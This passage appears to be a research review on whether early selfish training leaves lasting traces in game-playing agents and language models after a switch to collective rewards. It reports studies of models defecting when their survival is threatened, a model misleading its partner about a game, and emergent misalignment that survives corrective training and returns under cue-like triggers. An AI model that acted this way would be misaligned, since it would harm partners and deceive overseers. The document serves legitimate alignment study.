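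With full replay, in which the network trained on random samples from its entire history, the chance of a violation was still about 0.1 after all 20,000 rounds, almost the same as the formula gives. Without replay, the chance fell below 0.1 within about 30 rounds. That is too few for the network to have encountered most of the 144 situations again, so it must have applied what it learned in some of them to the rest.

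The contrast shows how much old records can matter when their rewards aren't corrected. The network kept training on records from the first phase, which still marked the task as the rewarded action. In Brennan and colleagues' setting, correcting these records would require people to judge every old situation again, but a designer who has stored all the agents' rewards can correct them with simple arithmetic.

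Training without replay makes good conduct just as easy to undo, so it is not a complete solution. In a second set of runs, the networks learned good conduct first, with about 139 exposures per situation, and then had task-only training. Networks without replay were violating the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four new exposures per situation, compared with 12 per cent after 21 exposures for those with full replay. Networks that replayed only their latest 2,000 records changed much faster than those that kept 20,000.

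Brennan and colleagues also took networks that had just learned good conduct and tested them with the task worth up to twice its highest value in training. At the top of that range, networks trained to predict rewards broke the rule 8 per cent of the time without replay and 9 per cent with it. Giving one network an extra input that marked the situations where people never reward the task raised the rate to 43 per cent. Networks trained to maximise their own reward had never broken the rule within their training range, but at the highest value they broke it 83 per cent of the time without replay and 69 per cent with it.

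None of these networks had gone through a task-only phase before the test, so their violations can't be a trace of one. Agents trained only on collective reward might also start to defect when apples become far more valuable than any they have seen in training.

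## Language models trained on selfish payoffs first

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest existing test of a switch from individual to collective reward. The researchers trained a small language model to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for its own points, then changed the reward to both players' combined points.

Such switches matter more as developers start to train language models in teams. Zarov and colleagues report that models trained together collaborate better than those trained separately. They also mention a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose training adds a bonus for collaboration to the team's reward.

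### The game and its rewards

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, a 2024 model with about two billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. In each round, the model received a prompt containing the payoffs and both players' previous moves, and had to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt never named the game, so that the model couldn't simply repeat material about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data.

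| What happens in a round | Model's own payoff | Summed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Only the opponent defects | 0 | 4 |
| Only the model defects | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

The summed payoff is a collective reward, equivalent to s = 0.5 apart from its size. A third reward subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against an opponent that had cooperated in the previous round, and was otherwise zero. This penalty enforces a rule of conduct regardless of what the opponent earns, so switching from the model's own payoff to the penalty only resembles a switch to collective reward. Under every reward, the model lost 6 points for answering with anything other than one of the two labels.

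Some models trained on one reward for all 1,000 episodes. Others trained on their own payoff for 500 episodes, then on either the summed payoff or the penalty for 500 more. The opponent was either tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that repeats the other player's last move, or a second language model learning at the same time. Each episode had five rounds against tit-for-tat, or three against another learner, followed by one weight update. The selfish phase therefore lasted at most 2,500 rounds. Tennant and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

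These payoffs come from Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where an agent's best choice doesn't depend on its history. Under the summed payoff, cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium. This makes the game a good test for a trace inside the model, because the incentives alone can't keep the model selfish.

Models trained on their own payoff against tit-for-tat learned to defect almost every time. A far-sighted player would cooperate, since constant defection earns 1 point per round against tit-for-tat and constant cooperation earns 3. The training probably credited each answer only with the points from its own round. If so, the model learned in the selfish phase to take an immediate gain that leads to a larger loss later, like an agent that harvests greedily in Harvest.

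### Less cooperation in training, similar play in tests

Both kinds of switch made the models more cooperative, including when two models learned together. But at the end of training, they still cooperated less than models that had received the summed payoff or the penalty for all 1,000 episodes. Rewards also varied widely for models that switched to the summed payoff. Tennant and colleagues suggest that these models were still unstable when training stopped because models learn to cooperate slowly from the summed payoff, even without a switch.

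The trained models then played five games against an opponent that chose at random. These games used new action labels, "action3" and "action4", to check that the models had not merely memorised the old ones. Models trained only on the summed payoff cooperated almost every time, regardless of the game or the opponent's last move. Models trained only on the penalty almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated, but mostly defected after it had defected.

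Tennant and colleagues write that the switched models "play similarly" in the tests to models given a purely moral reward throughout training. Elsewhere they report that models without a purely moral reward throughout, a group that includes the switched models, fell further short of the best possible moral score because they had learned to cooperate less. Both statements could be true if the shortfall was small, but the researchers did not test it statistically, and five runs per condition could easily miss a modest trace.

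The choice of games also affects what a trace would look like. The table shows the players' average combined earnings per round, calculated from the payoffs, if the model always made the same choice against a random opponent.

| Test game | Model always cooperates | Model always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
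| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, so the total payoff depends only on whether their choices match. In defective coordination, the players do best if both choose the action labelled defection. A leftover habit of defecting would raise the total payoff in this game and could be mistaken for concern about the group. The models trained only on the total payoff did poorly in this game because they kept cooperating, which suggests they had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

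### A possible trace, or a preference for a label

The best candidate for a trace comes from prompts that showed no payoffs. Each prompt described a game with another agent and gave that agent's last move, and the model then chose its own. Models that had switched from their own payoff to the penalty stood out for repaying defection with defection, as the selfish models did, while models trained only on the penalty stood out for repaying cooperation. Models that had switched to the summed payoff repaid cooperation with cooperation more often than chance, as did models trained only on the summed payoff.

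The rewards may explain this. The penalty applies only after the opponent has cooperated. After the opponent defects, the model gets zero whatever it does, so the second phase gives it no reason to drop a selfish habit in that situation. The summed payoff is always lower when the model defects, so training on it discourages the habit in every situation. A selfish response may therefore survive wherever the new reward is the same whether or not the model defects.

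But the evidence for this is weak. These prompts had no payoffs, so "action3" counted as cooperation only because it came first, like "action1" in training. Tennant and colleagues note that a model might simply have learned to pick the first label.

Other tests strengthen that worry. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish models appeared very moral because they kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation, while the models with moral training looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish models look more cooperative than the others, although smaller rearrangements had little effect.

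The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to prefer a label or a position. For such a model, giving up selfishness may mean little more than answering "action1" instead of "action2". Agents in Harvest would have to learn restraint over many steps, so how easily a model switches labels is weak evidence of how easily they would give up selfishness.

Another test used language closer to everyday speech, describing two flatmates who could clean their flat or wait for the other to do it, without giving any numbers. The models' answers became more random, but models trained on their own payoff still leaned towards waiting, and models with only moral training still leaned towards cleaning.

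### Half as much moral training

The switched models may have cooperated less at the end of training because they had less training with a moral reward, rather than because of selfishness. They had only 500 episodes with that reward, while the models they fell short of had 1,000. Tennant and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference.

The study's recordings would allow a fairer comparison, between the switched models at episode 1,000 and the never-selfish models at episode 500. At those points both have had 500 episodes of the same moral reward, as the basic test for a trace requires. The switched models would have an advantage because they had already learned during the selfish phase to give permitted answers, which the original model rarely did. If they still cooperated less, that would be fairly strong evidence of a trace.

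The training method may also have made selfishness easier to remove. Tennant and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a set of added ones about 5 per cent as large. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the original model remained the reference point after the switch, this penalty would also have discouraged the selfish habits. A game-playing agent that starts from random weights has no comparable earlier behaviour to return to.

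Nobody has measured how quickly these models relearn selfishness, and even a fair comparison of cooperation would not show it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that a relearning test, like the one proposed for game-playing agents, would be worthwhile. It trained language models on one kind of text, then another, then the first again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models readapted in the third.

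Some evidence suggests that language models can end up different despite identical final training. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained models on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and varied a setting that controls how strongly training holds a model to its starting point. Some models trained for 200 steps at the final value. Others first trained for 200 steps at twice that value, then for the same 200 steps at the final value. The second group scored lower on logic (−0.12 against 0.29), and did so for all five seeds.

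The worse result came after more total training, so lack of practice can't explain it. Too much practice still could, because no group spent all 400 steps at the final value. The experiment also changed a technical setting rather than whose results counted, so it shows only that the route to a final setting can matter.

### Selfish and cooperative models trained separately

Larger models also become selfish when training rewards them only for their own results. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, in three two-player games, and all the models ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma they started out more cooperative, presumably because of their earlier training on human text and preferences, but they lost this tendency once the reward favoured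 defection.

Here the change ran in the opposite direction, with a selfish tendency replacing an earlier cooperative one. This suggests that the current reward can override an earlier disposition, which is encouraging for a switch to collective reward. But Piche and colleagues did not check whether these models would relearn cooperation faster than models that had never been cooperative.

Their most elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, shows what separate models learn from individual and summed rewards. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand but 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they split the coins in proportion to their claims. They earn the most together by telling the truth about their hands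 and giving every coin to the winner, which averages 50 points each. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5.

The figures below are mean rewards per round for versions of Qwen with seven billion weights, from eight seeds.

| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward, individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward, summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward, individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |

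No model in this comparison switched rewards, but the figures can be used to estimate when earlier selfish training would matter. If the selfish and cooperative ways of playing were the only options, two selfish models would have no incentive to change until each kept less than about 70 per cent of its own reward. Two cooperative models would have no incentive to defect until each kept about 98 per cent. Between those values, a pair would keep playing the way it first learned. A full switch to summed reward is well outside this range, so it would favour cooperation even for a selfish pair.

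The habits a model would have to unlearn depend on its partner in the selfish phase. Models that trained against copies of themselves usually told the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin, so after a switch they would mainly need to claim less. When Piche and colleagues instead trained a model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, it sometimes misled its partner about which hand wins. After a switch, that model would have to stop deceiving its partner as well as claim fewer coins.

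The last row of the table suggests that models trained on the summed reward would be useful partners for detecting leftover greed. They did not protect themselves against exploitation, so they would let a formerly selfish model take too much. Partners that punish greed could hide any that remains. Piche and colleagues trained such partners with a method that also takes the other player's interests into account, and these partners lost only slightly to selfish models, earning 26.2 against 30.0.

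### How far a disposition spreads

A selfish training phase matters more if its effects spread beyond the games used in training, and Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that they can. They trained one version of GPT-4o on worked examples of self-interested play in simple economic games, and another on examples that balanced self-interest against a moral rule of considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

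The researchers then asked both versions about self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people. Both gave answers that favored such cars in principle, but the self-interested version's stated willingness to buy one fell when family members would be on board. The moral version's stayed the same.

In a second test, the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the price that standard theory predicts for rivals, and the moral version charged less. The moral version also charged less when the prompt encouraged the firms to keep prices high. Cooperation between sellers harms their customers, so a test for leftover selfishness has to specify whose rewards count.

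*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, suggests that the type of game affects how far training carries over to other settings. The researchers rewarded language models for moral play in purely numerical games, then placed them in unrelated interactive settings. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, but only when the models had trained on repeated public goods games rather than two-player games. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

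*Pedagogical Games* studied how moral training spreads, and selfish habits may spread differently. If they spread in the same way, the two-player game in Tennant and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to leave a broad trace. A selfish phase in a public goods game, followed by a collective phase, would be a harder test.

### Selfish games before cooperative ones

Nobody appears to have trained a language model's weights on selfish and collective rewards in both orders. The closest substitute is *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, in which groups did worse in a final game about contributing to a common fund if they had first played a series of simpler games. The first games in the series were very short prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting is the sensible choice.

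After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the record of play, and the researchers added it to the agents' next prompts. They also ran the same games in random order, and ran them in the original order with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully" instead of the lessons.

| Preparation for the final game | Mean payoff | Compared with no preparation |
|---|---|---|
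| None | 211.7 | – |
| One short public goods game | 199.0 | −6% |
| All the games in random order | 182.0 | −14% |
| Prisoner's dilemmas first | 153.6 | −27% |
| Prisoner's dilemmas first, bland advice | 251.1 | +19% |

The agents earned about 28 fewer tokens when they played the prisoner's dilemmas first than when the order was random. With around 30 groups in each condition, the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

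The last row shows that the games did not cause the harm. Agents that played the same games in the same order but received bland advice did better than agents with no preparation. The written strategic lessons had taught agents to expect defection. This pessimism appeared in 62 per cent of the examined reasoning from agents with those lessons, but in less than 5 per cent from agents with bland advice. One agent decided to defect from the first round so that it would not be the only cooperator, although the final game was longer and allowed players to punish free riders.

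No weights changed, so this trace was in the prompt. It resembles a replay buffer that still holds rewards from the selfish phase, except that a person can read the lessons and delete the misleading ones. Language-model agents that keep notes could also carry selfish expectations into a collective phase this way, even if their weights held no trace.

The agents pursued their own payoffs throughout, so the experiment did not include a switch to collective rewards. It also had no group that began with games that reward cooperation. Without such a group, it is unclear whether lessons about defection are especially harmful or whether agents apply any early lesson too rigidly.

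## Whether selfish behaviour returns under pressure

Formerly selfish agents that cooperate at the end of collective training may still defect when conditions get harder. Agents that never had a selfish phase may do the same, because pressure changes which actions pay. Selfishness has resurfaced only if the formerly selfish group changes more than the comparison group does:

resurfacing = (F<sub>under pressure</sub> − F<sub>before</sub>) − (C<sub>under pressure</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>)

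Here F is the defection rate among formerly selfish agents and C is the rate in the comparison group. If F rises from 5 to 45 per cent under pressure and C rises from 5 to 40 per cent, pressure alone accounts for 35 points of the rise in F, and the selfish past accounts for at most 5. If the pressure is so strong that everyone defects, the formula gives zero whatever the agents' history, so an experimenter should increase the pressure in small steps and record when defection rises in each group.

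### What each kind of pressure would reveal

| Pressure | What agents with no selfish past would do | What would suggest a trace |
|---|---|---|
| The collective reward stops | Learn to defect, if defecting now pays | Learning to defect in fewer steps |
| Food runs short, or survival is at stake | Take more for themselves once restraint becomes dangerous | Giving way at a milder threat |
| Partners defect | Retaliate or let themselves be exploited, depending on their training | Defecting for longer after the partners cooperate again |
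| All payoffs grow or shrink together | Carry on as before under a team reward | Defecting more although the incentives are the same |

Game-playing agents usually can't see how their reward is calculated. If their weights are frozen, ending the collective reward or making apples worth more won't change their behaviour, so those two tests work only while the agents are still learning. Scarcity and hostile partners change what an agent observes, so they could expose a trace of selfish training immediately. A language model can react immediately to all four changes if the prompt describes them.

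### When the collective reward stops

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), pairs of learners played social dilemmas alongside a planning agent, a program that gave them extra rewards or penalties based on their choices. Pairs with a planner learned to cooperate, while pairs without one learned to defect. The researchers then turned the planner off for some of the cooperating pairs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the same kind of test, with 4,000 episodes before the planner was turned off and 4,000 after. In that test, one or both players learned to defect again in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. Without the extra rewards, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in either game, but it is in a stag hunt, so cooperation there can continue after the planner is turned off.

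These players had the planner from the start, so their return to defection can't be a trace of an earlier selfish phase. The planner also needed to give out less reward over time, because once the players were cooperating, it could stop rewarding them and rely on penalties for defection, which it seldom had to impose.

Helpfulness can disappear in the same way when there is nobody to exploit. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) placed a helper on a small grid where a boulder blocked another player's path to a goal. A simulated caregiver rewarded the helper whenever the other player reached the goal. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, an ordinary learner soon stopped moving boulders, because moving around carried a small penalty and no longer brought any reward.

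Another version of the helper had a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was present. The helper's reward was

U = R<sub>environment</sub> + P·R<sub>caregiver</sub> + (1 − P)·R<sub>predicted</sub>

where P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This helper went on helping, even on new maps. The method depends on accurate predictions, however. In a simpler task without a second player, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the prediction network on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent's predicted reward rose but it reached the goal less often, because it had learned to move in loops that the faulty network scored highly.

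A designer could use the same method to keep agents cooperating after the collective reward stops. The method could also preserve the influence of earlier selfish incentives. If the prediction network trained on rewards from both phases, its predictions would mix individual and collective rewards, similar to how a replay buffer mixes them when its old records are not corrected.

Collective training without a selfish phase can also produce cooperation that depends on enforcement. Zarov and colleagues tested a small version of their team-trained language model in a public goods game it had not been trained on. When players could punish one another, the model contributed 94 to 97 per cent of its money at every stage of training. Without punishment, it contributed 81 per cent after 100 training steps, 31 per cent after 150 and about half after 200. In a stag hunt, it chose the stag less and less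 often after step 100, and its reasoning referred more to the safety of the guaranteed payoff. If the model had first gone through a selfish phase, that phase would have seemed an obvious explanation for these results.

### Threats to survival

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) measured how nine language models behave when cooperating could eliminate them from the game. Its test, MoralSim, consists of repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Some versions are neutral, while others add a moral reason to cooperate. In the moral versions, the players are business partners who have promised to report their earnings truthfully, AI companies that could train on private data, or manufacturers that could save money by polluting. In half the settings, the game ends early if the model's payoff falls below a minimum.

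The table shows how often five of the models cooperated in the moral versions, or what share of their money they contributed. The figures are averages of the paper's results for each setting, with both games weighted equally.

| Model | No survival risk | Survival risk | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 60% | 75% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 46% | 79% | 32% |
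| o3-mini | 62% | 32% | 52% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 45% | 54% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 11% | 25% | 5% |

Backmann and colleagues found that all nine models cooperated less when their survival was at risk. Some drops were much larger than the averages suggest. With a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma about private data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in every round when its survival was not at risk, but in only 2 per cent of rounds when it was. In the public goods version, its contributions stayed at 98 per cent, while o3-mini's fell from 100 per cent to zero.

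Much of this may be prudence. In the moral versions, GPT-4o stayed above the minimum in only 54 per cent of the rounds in which it could have fallen below it, compared with 100 per cent in the neutral versions, where it cooperated far less. When the risk is that high, an agent has a reason to protect itself, whatever its history.

Prudence is a weaker explanation for o3-mini's change. In a public goods game where both players start with the same amount, each ends the round with more than it had if both contribute everything. The model may have reacted to the mention of bankruptcy, or to the possibility that its partner would stop contributing.

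These models are more than a year old, and none had a known selfish phase followed by a collective one, so the results measure the effect of pressure itself. That effect is large enough to hide a modest trace of early selfish incentives. High stakes had a similar effect on Brennan and colleagues' game-playing networks, which broke their rule more often when the task became unusually valuable, though they had no earlier task-only phase.

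In Harvest, an experimenter could apply this kind of pressure by gradually lowering the chance that apples regrow. If formerly selfish agents began stripping patches while apples were still fairly plentiful and the comparison agents were still holding back, they would be showing a trace. If both groups began at the same level of scarcity, the shortage would be enough to explain the behaviour.

### Partners that defect

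Of the five models in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reacted most to its partner, cooperating more than twice as often with a cooperator as with a defector. DeepSeek-R1 responded to its partner in the public goods game but defected almost constantly in the prisoner's dilemma. Because it already defected so often there, a test under pressure could detect little further increase.

GPT-4o sometimes cooperated more with a defector than with a cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma about private data, with no threat to survival, it cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds with a constant defector and in 40 per cent with a constant cooperator. The reported spread suggests that, with the constant cooperator, it always cooperated in two runs and never in the other three. With only five runs per setting, one run switching from always cooperating to never cooperating would lower the average by 20 points, which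 could easily be mistaken for a return of selfish behaviour.

Past defections may also affect an agent's choices more when it can see more of them. *CoopShift* (2026) compared 21 versions of language models from seven families and different stages of training. When the models could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 8 percentage points on average in models trained to follow instructions and by about 11 in those with further alignment training. Formerly selfish agents and their controls should therefore see equally long histories.

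Retaliation alone is weak evidence of a selfish past. Piche and colleagues' models, trained only on summed rewards, let selfish partners exploit them, so an agent that retaliates may simply have learned a useful defence. Tennant and colleagues' models that switched from their own payoff to a moral penalty did defect in response to defection, but the penalty did not discourage this.

A better test would have the partner defect for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. An agent that defects only to protect itself has no reason to continue once it can trust its partner, although it may need some time to learn that it can. If formerly selfish agents took longer than the comparison agents to resume cooperating, or never did, the difference would be harder to explain as self-protection.

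### When payoffs grow or shrink

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged under a team reward, or at any other fixed value of s.

Other ways of encouraging cooperation are more fragile. Altmann and colleagues studied methods in which agents reward or penalise one another. In one of them, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Two cooperators each gain 2x, a lone defector loses x, and its victim gains x. In the notation used earlier for the four payoffs, cooperation is the best choice against both kinds of partner only if

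x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

Altmann and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, so x must be at least 1. In the next table, x stays at 1 while the payoffs grow.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Against a cooperator: cooperate or defect | Against a defector: cooperate or defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or −1 | −2 or −2 |
| 2 | 0 or −1 | −5 or −4 |
| 4 | −2 or −1 | −11 or −8 |

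With the original payoffs, cooperating is never worse than defecting. When the payoffs double, the best choice is to match the partner, so a selfish past could decide the outcome, as in the earlier games with two equilibria. When the payoffs are four times the original, defecting is better whatever the partner does.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed tokens with differences between the agents' rewards. An agent whose reward is at least as high as it expected sends that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent then adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes a lone defector and its victim swap payoffs. Because the differences scale with the payoffs, cooperation remains the better choice whatever the size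 of the payoffs, provided the agents report honestly.

The experiments covered the prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game for two or four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Rewards rose steadily, rose in steps, shrank towards zero or fluctuated during training, and the researchers ran every combination 20 times. The results for the four methods were:

- DRIVE kept the agents cooperating throughout, apart from brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero.
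- MATE worked well with constant rewards, but under changing rewards it held up only in Harvest with a steady rise. In some cases it did worse than having no incentives at all.
- Learned incentives, in which each agent trains a network to decide how much to reward the others, remained stable in the four-player coin game and deteriorated elsewhere.
- Inequity aversion never beat ordinary selfish learning in the coin games under changing rewards.

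The size of the payoffs doesn't explain why inequity aversion fails in the prisoner's dilemma. With the setting that Altmann and colleagues took from Hughes and colleagues (β = 0.05), a lone defector still gets −0.15, while each agent gets −1 when both cooperate. The incentive to defect against a cooperator therefore remains at every payoff scale. Removing it would require a β above one third.

All these agents learned from scratch while the rewards were changing, so they are another example of agents failing without a selfish past. Rescaling every payoff under a team reward would be a cleaner way to look for traces of early selfishness, because it leaves the incentives unchanged. The learning algorithm would have to correct for the size of the rewards, as Altmann and colleagues' algorithm did, because larger rewards can otherwise cause larger weight updates.

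Changing only some of the payoffs still changes the incentives. *CoopShift* found that cooperation fell when cooperating meant giving up more or defecting earned more, and that it fell further in models with instruction or alignment training than in models with neither. Later training had made those models more sensitive to payoffs, so a strong reaction to temptation is not necessarily a return to an old habit.

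### Bad behaviour that survives correction

The closest evidence on early training followed by correction comes from language models. Training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 this way, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation.

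After the full repair, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to eight ordinary test questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent. That is only about ten answers, given 100 answers per question from each of three training runs. The original model gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. So the repair removed nearly all the bad behaviour, and what remained appeared mainly in a setting that resembled the early training.

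Mixing the good and bad examples left much more misaligned behaviour. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions but to 22.3 per cent of those with the coding prompt. The cue can also be only loosely related to the training examples. Another model learned from recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and the other dishes were safe. It gave a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when a user was bored on a road trip.

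A pressure test should recreate the conditions in which the agents learned to be selfish, as well as make the task harder. If they learned selfishness on crowded maps, a shortage of apples on an uncrowded map might not bring it back. The comparison agents would need the same test, in case crowding itself causes defection.

### Relapse after further training

A model can also remain easier to corrupt after its rate of misaligned answers returns to normal. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a longer first stage also sped up relearning when that stage consisted of harmful advice. The researchers used correct advice to bring every model back to about its original rate of misaligned answers before training it on harmful advice again, so the faster relapses did not come from a worse starting point. Returning to harmful advice after correct advice resembles removing a collective reward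 and bringing back the individual one.

A difference was also measurable before the relapse began. After 1,024 steps of first-stage training on harmful advice and the later correction, one of the models, Gemma-2-2B, gave each word or word fragment of that advice about 20 per cent more probability than the original model did, in all three runs. Part of this increase may come from the correction, since correct advice probably shares many words and topics with harmful advice and the original model had been trained on neither. In similar tests with film reviews and with safety training, though, the difference grew steadily with the length of the first stage, which the correction alone would not explain.

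*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation for such relapses, based on how much data was used to train each behaviour. In their theory, a small amount of new training disturbs what a model learned from each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If a model's original training used a thousand times as much text as its safety training, new training would disturb the safety behaviour roughly a thousand times as much as the original behaviour.

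To test the first of two predictions, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training error was lower when later versions were trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on a set of general instructions, the error was 0.167 going from the last version to the first and 0.235 going the other way. To test the second prediction, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe answers or favourable film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more training before fine-tuning.

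Later work has complicated this account. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that models returned quickly to their original behaviour however long the first stage had lasted, and that harmful training was as easy to reverse as safety training. It also argues that a pull towards the original model can't explain why equally well-behaved models relapse at different speeds. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts that this pull exists but attributes much of the drift to training examples that the aligned model predicts badly, which therefore change its weights most.

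If Ji and colleagues' theory applied to game-playing agents, the relative length of the phases would matter more than their order. A selfish phase much longer than the collective phase would leave agents with a strong tendency to return to selfishness, while phases of equal length would leave no special tendency to do so. But the theory assumes that one dataset is far larger than the other. In their experiments, Ji and colleagues reversed behaviour by training directly on bad examples, and did not test whether hardship alone would bring the old behaviour back.

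### How far the comparison with selfish agents goes

These language models learned by copying examples, not by receiving an individual reward and then a share of a group's reward. Writing insecure code or giving harmful advice is also not a way to gain at a teammate's expense. The results show that a disposition can survive correction and depend on context. Selfishness could plausibly do the same, but the results don't show that this is likely.

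Game-playing agents learn by reinforcement, which, as noted earlier, tends to erase less of a model's other behaviour than copying examples does. This difference makes a lasting trace of early selfish incentives more likely in these agents.

Another difference suggests that selfish behaviour is less likely to return in Harvest. Dubiński and colleagues corrected their models with ordinary conversations, which rarely resembled the coding tasks where the bad behaviour began. Agents in Harvest normally spend the collective phase on the same maps, with the same choices, and each greedy act now earns them less. A trace would have to survive in situations that the collective phase left out.

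The most direct remedy is to cover more situations in the collective phase. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* compared four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in ten different styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety behaviour faster, even when they started out equally safe. This suggests varying the maps, partners and levels of scarcity when training game-playing agents on collective rewards. However, the safety examples varied only in wording, so the benefit for agents is untested.

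Some developers instead label the early phase by adding an instruction to the bad examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction rather than adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6 per cent if it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 per cent after training on another model's answers and reasoning, and 6.3 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning. An earlier set of answers, written without reasoning, had led to a rate of 18.4 per cent.

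The equivalent for a game-playing agent is the earlier design that takes s as an input. It has the same drawback, since setting s to 1 would bring back the selfish policy. The language-model results suggest that inputs that only resemble the label could sometimes bring it back too. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, even an instruction with the opposite meaning triggered the unwanted behaviour in some models.
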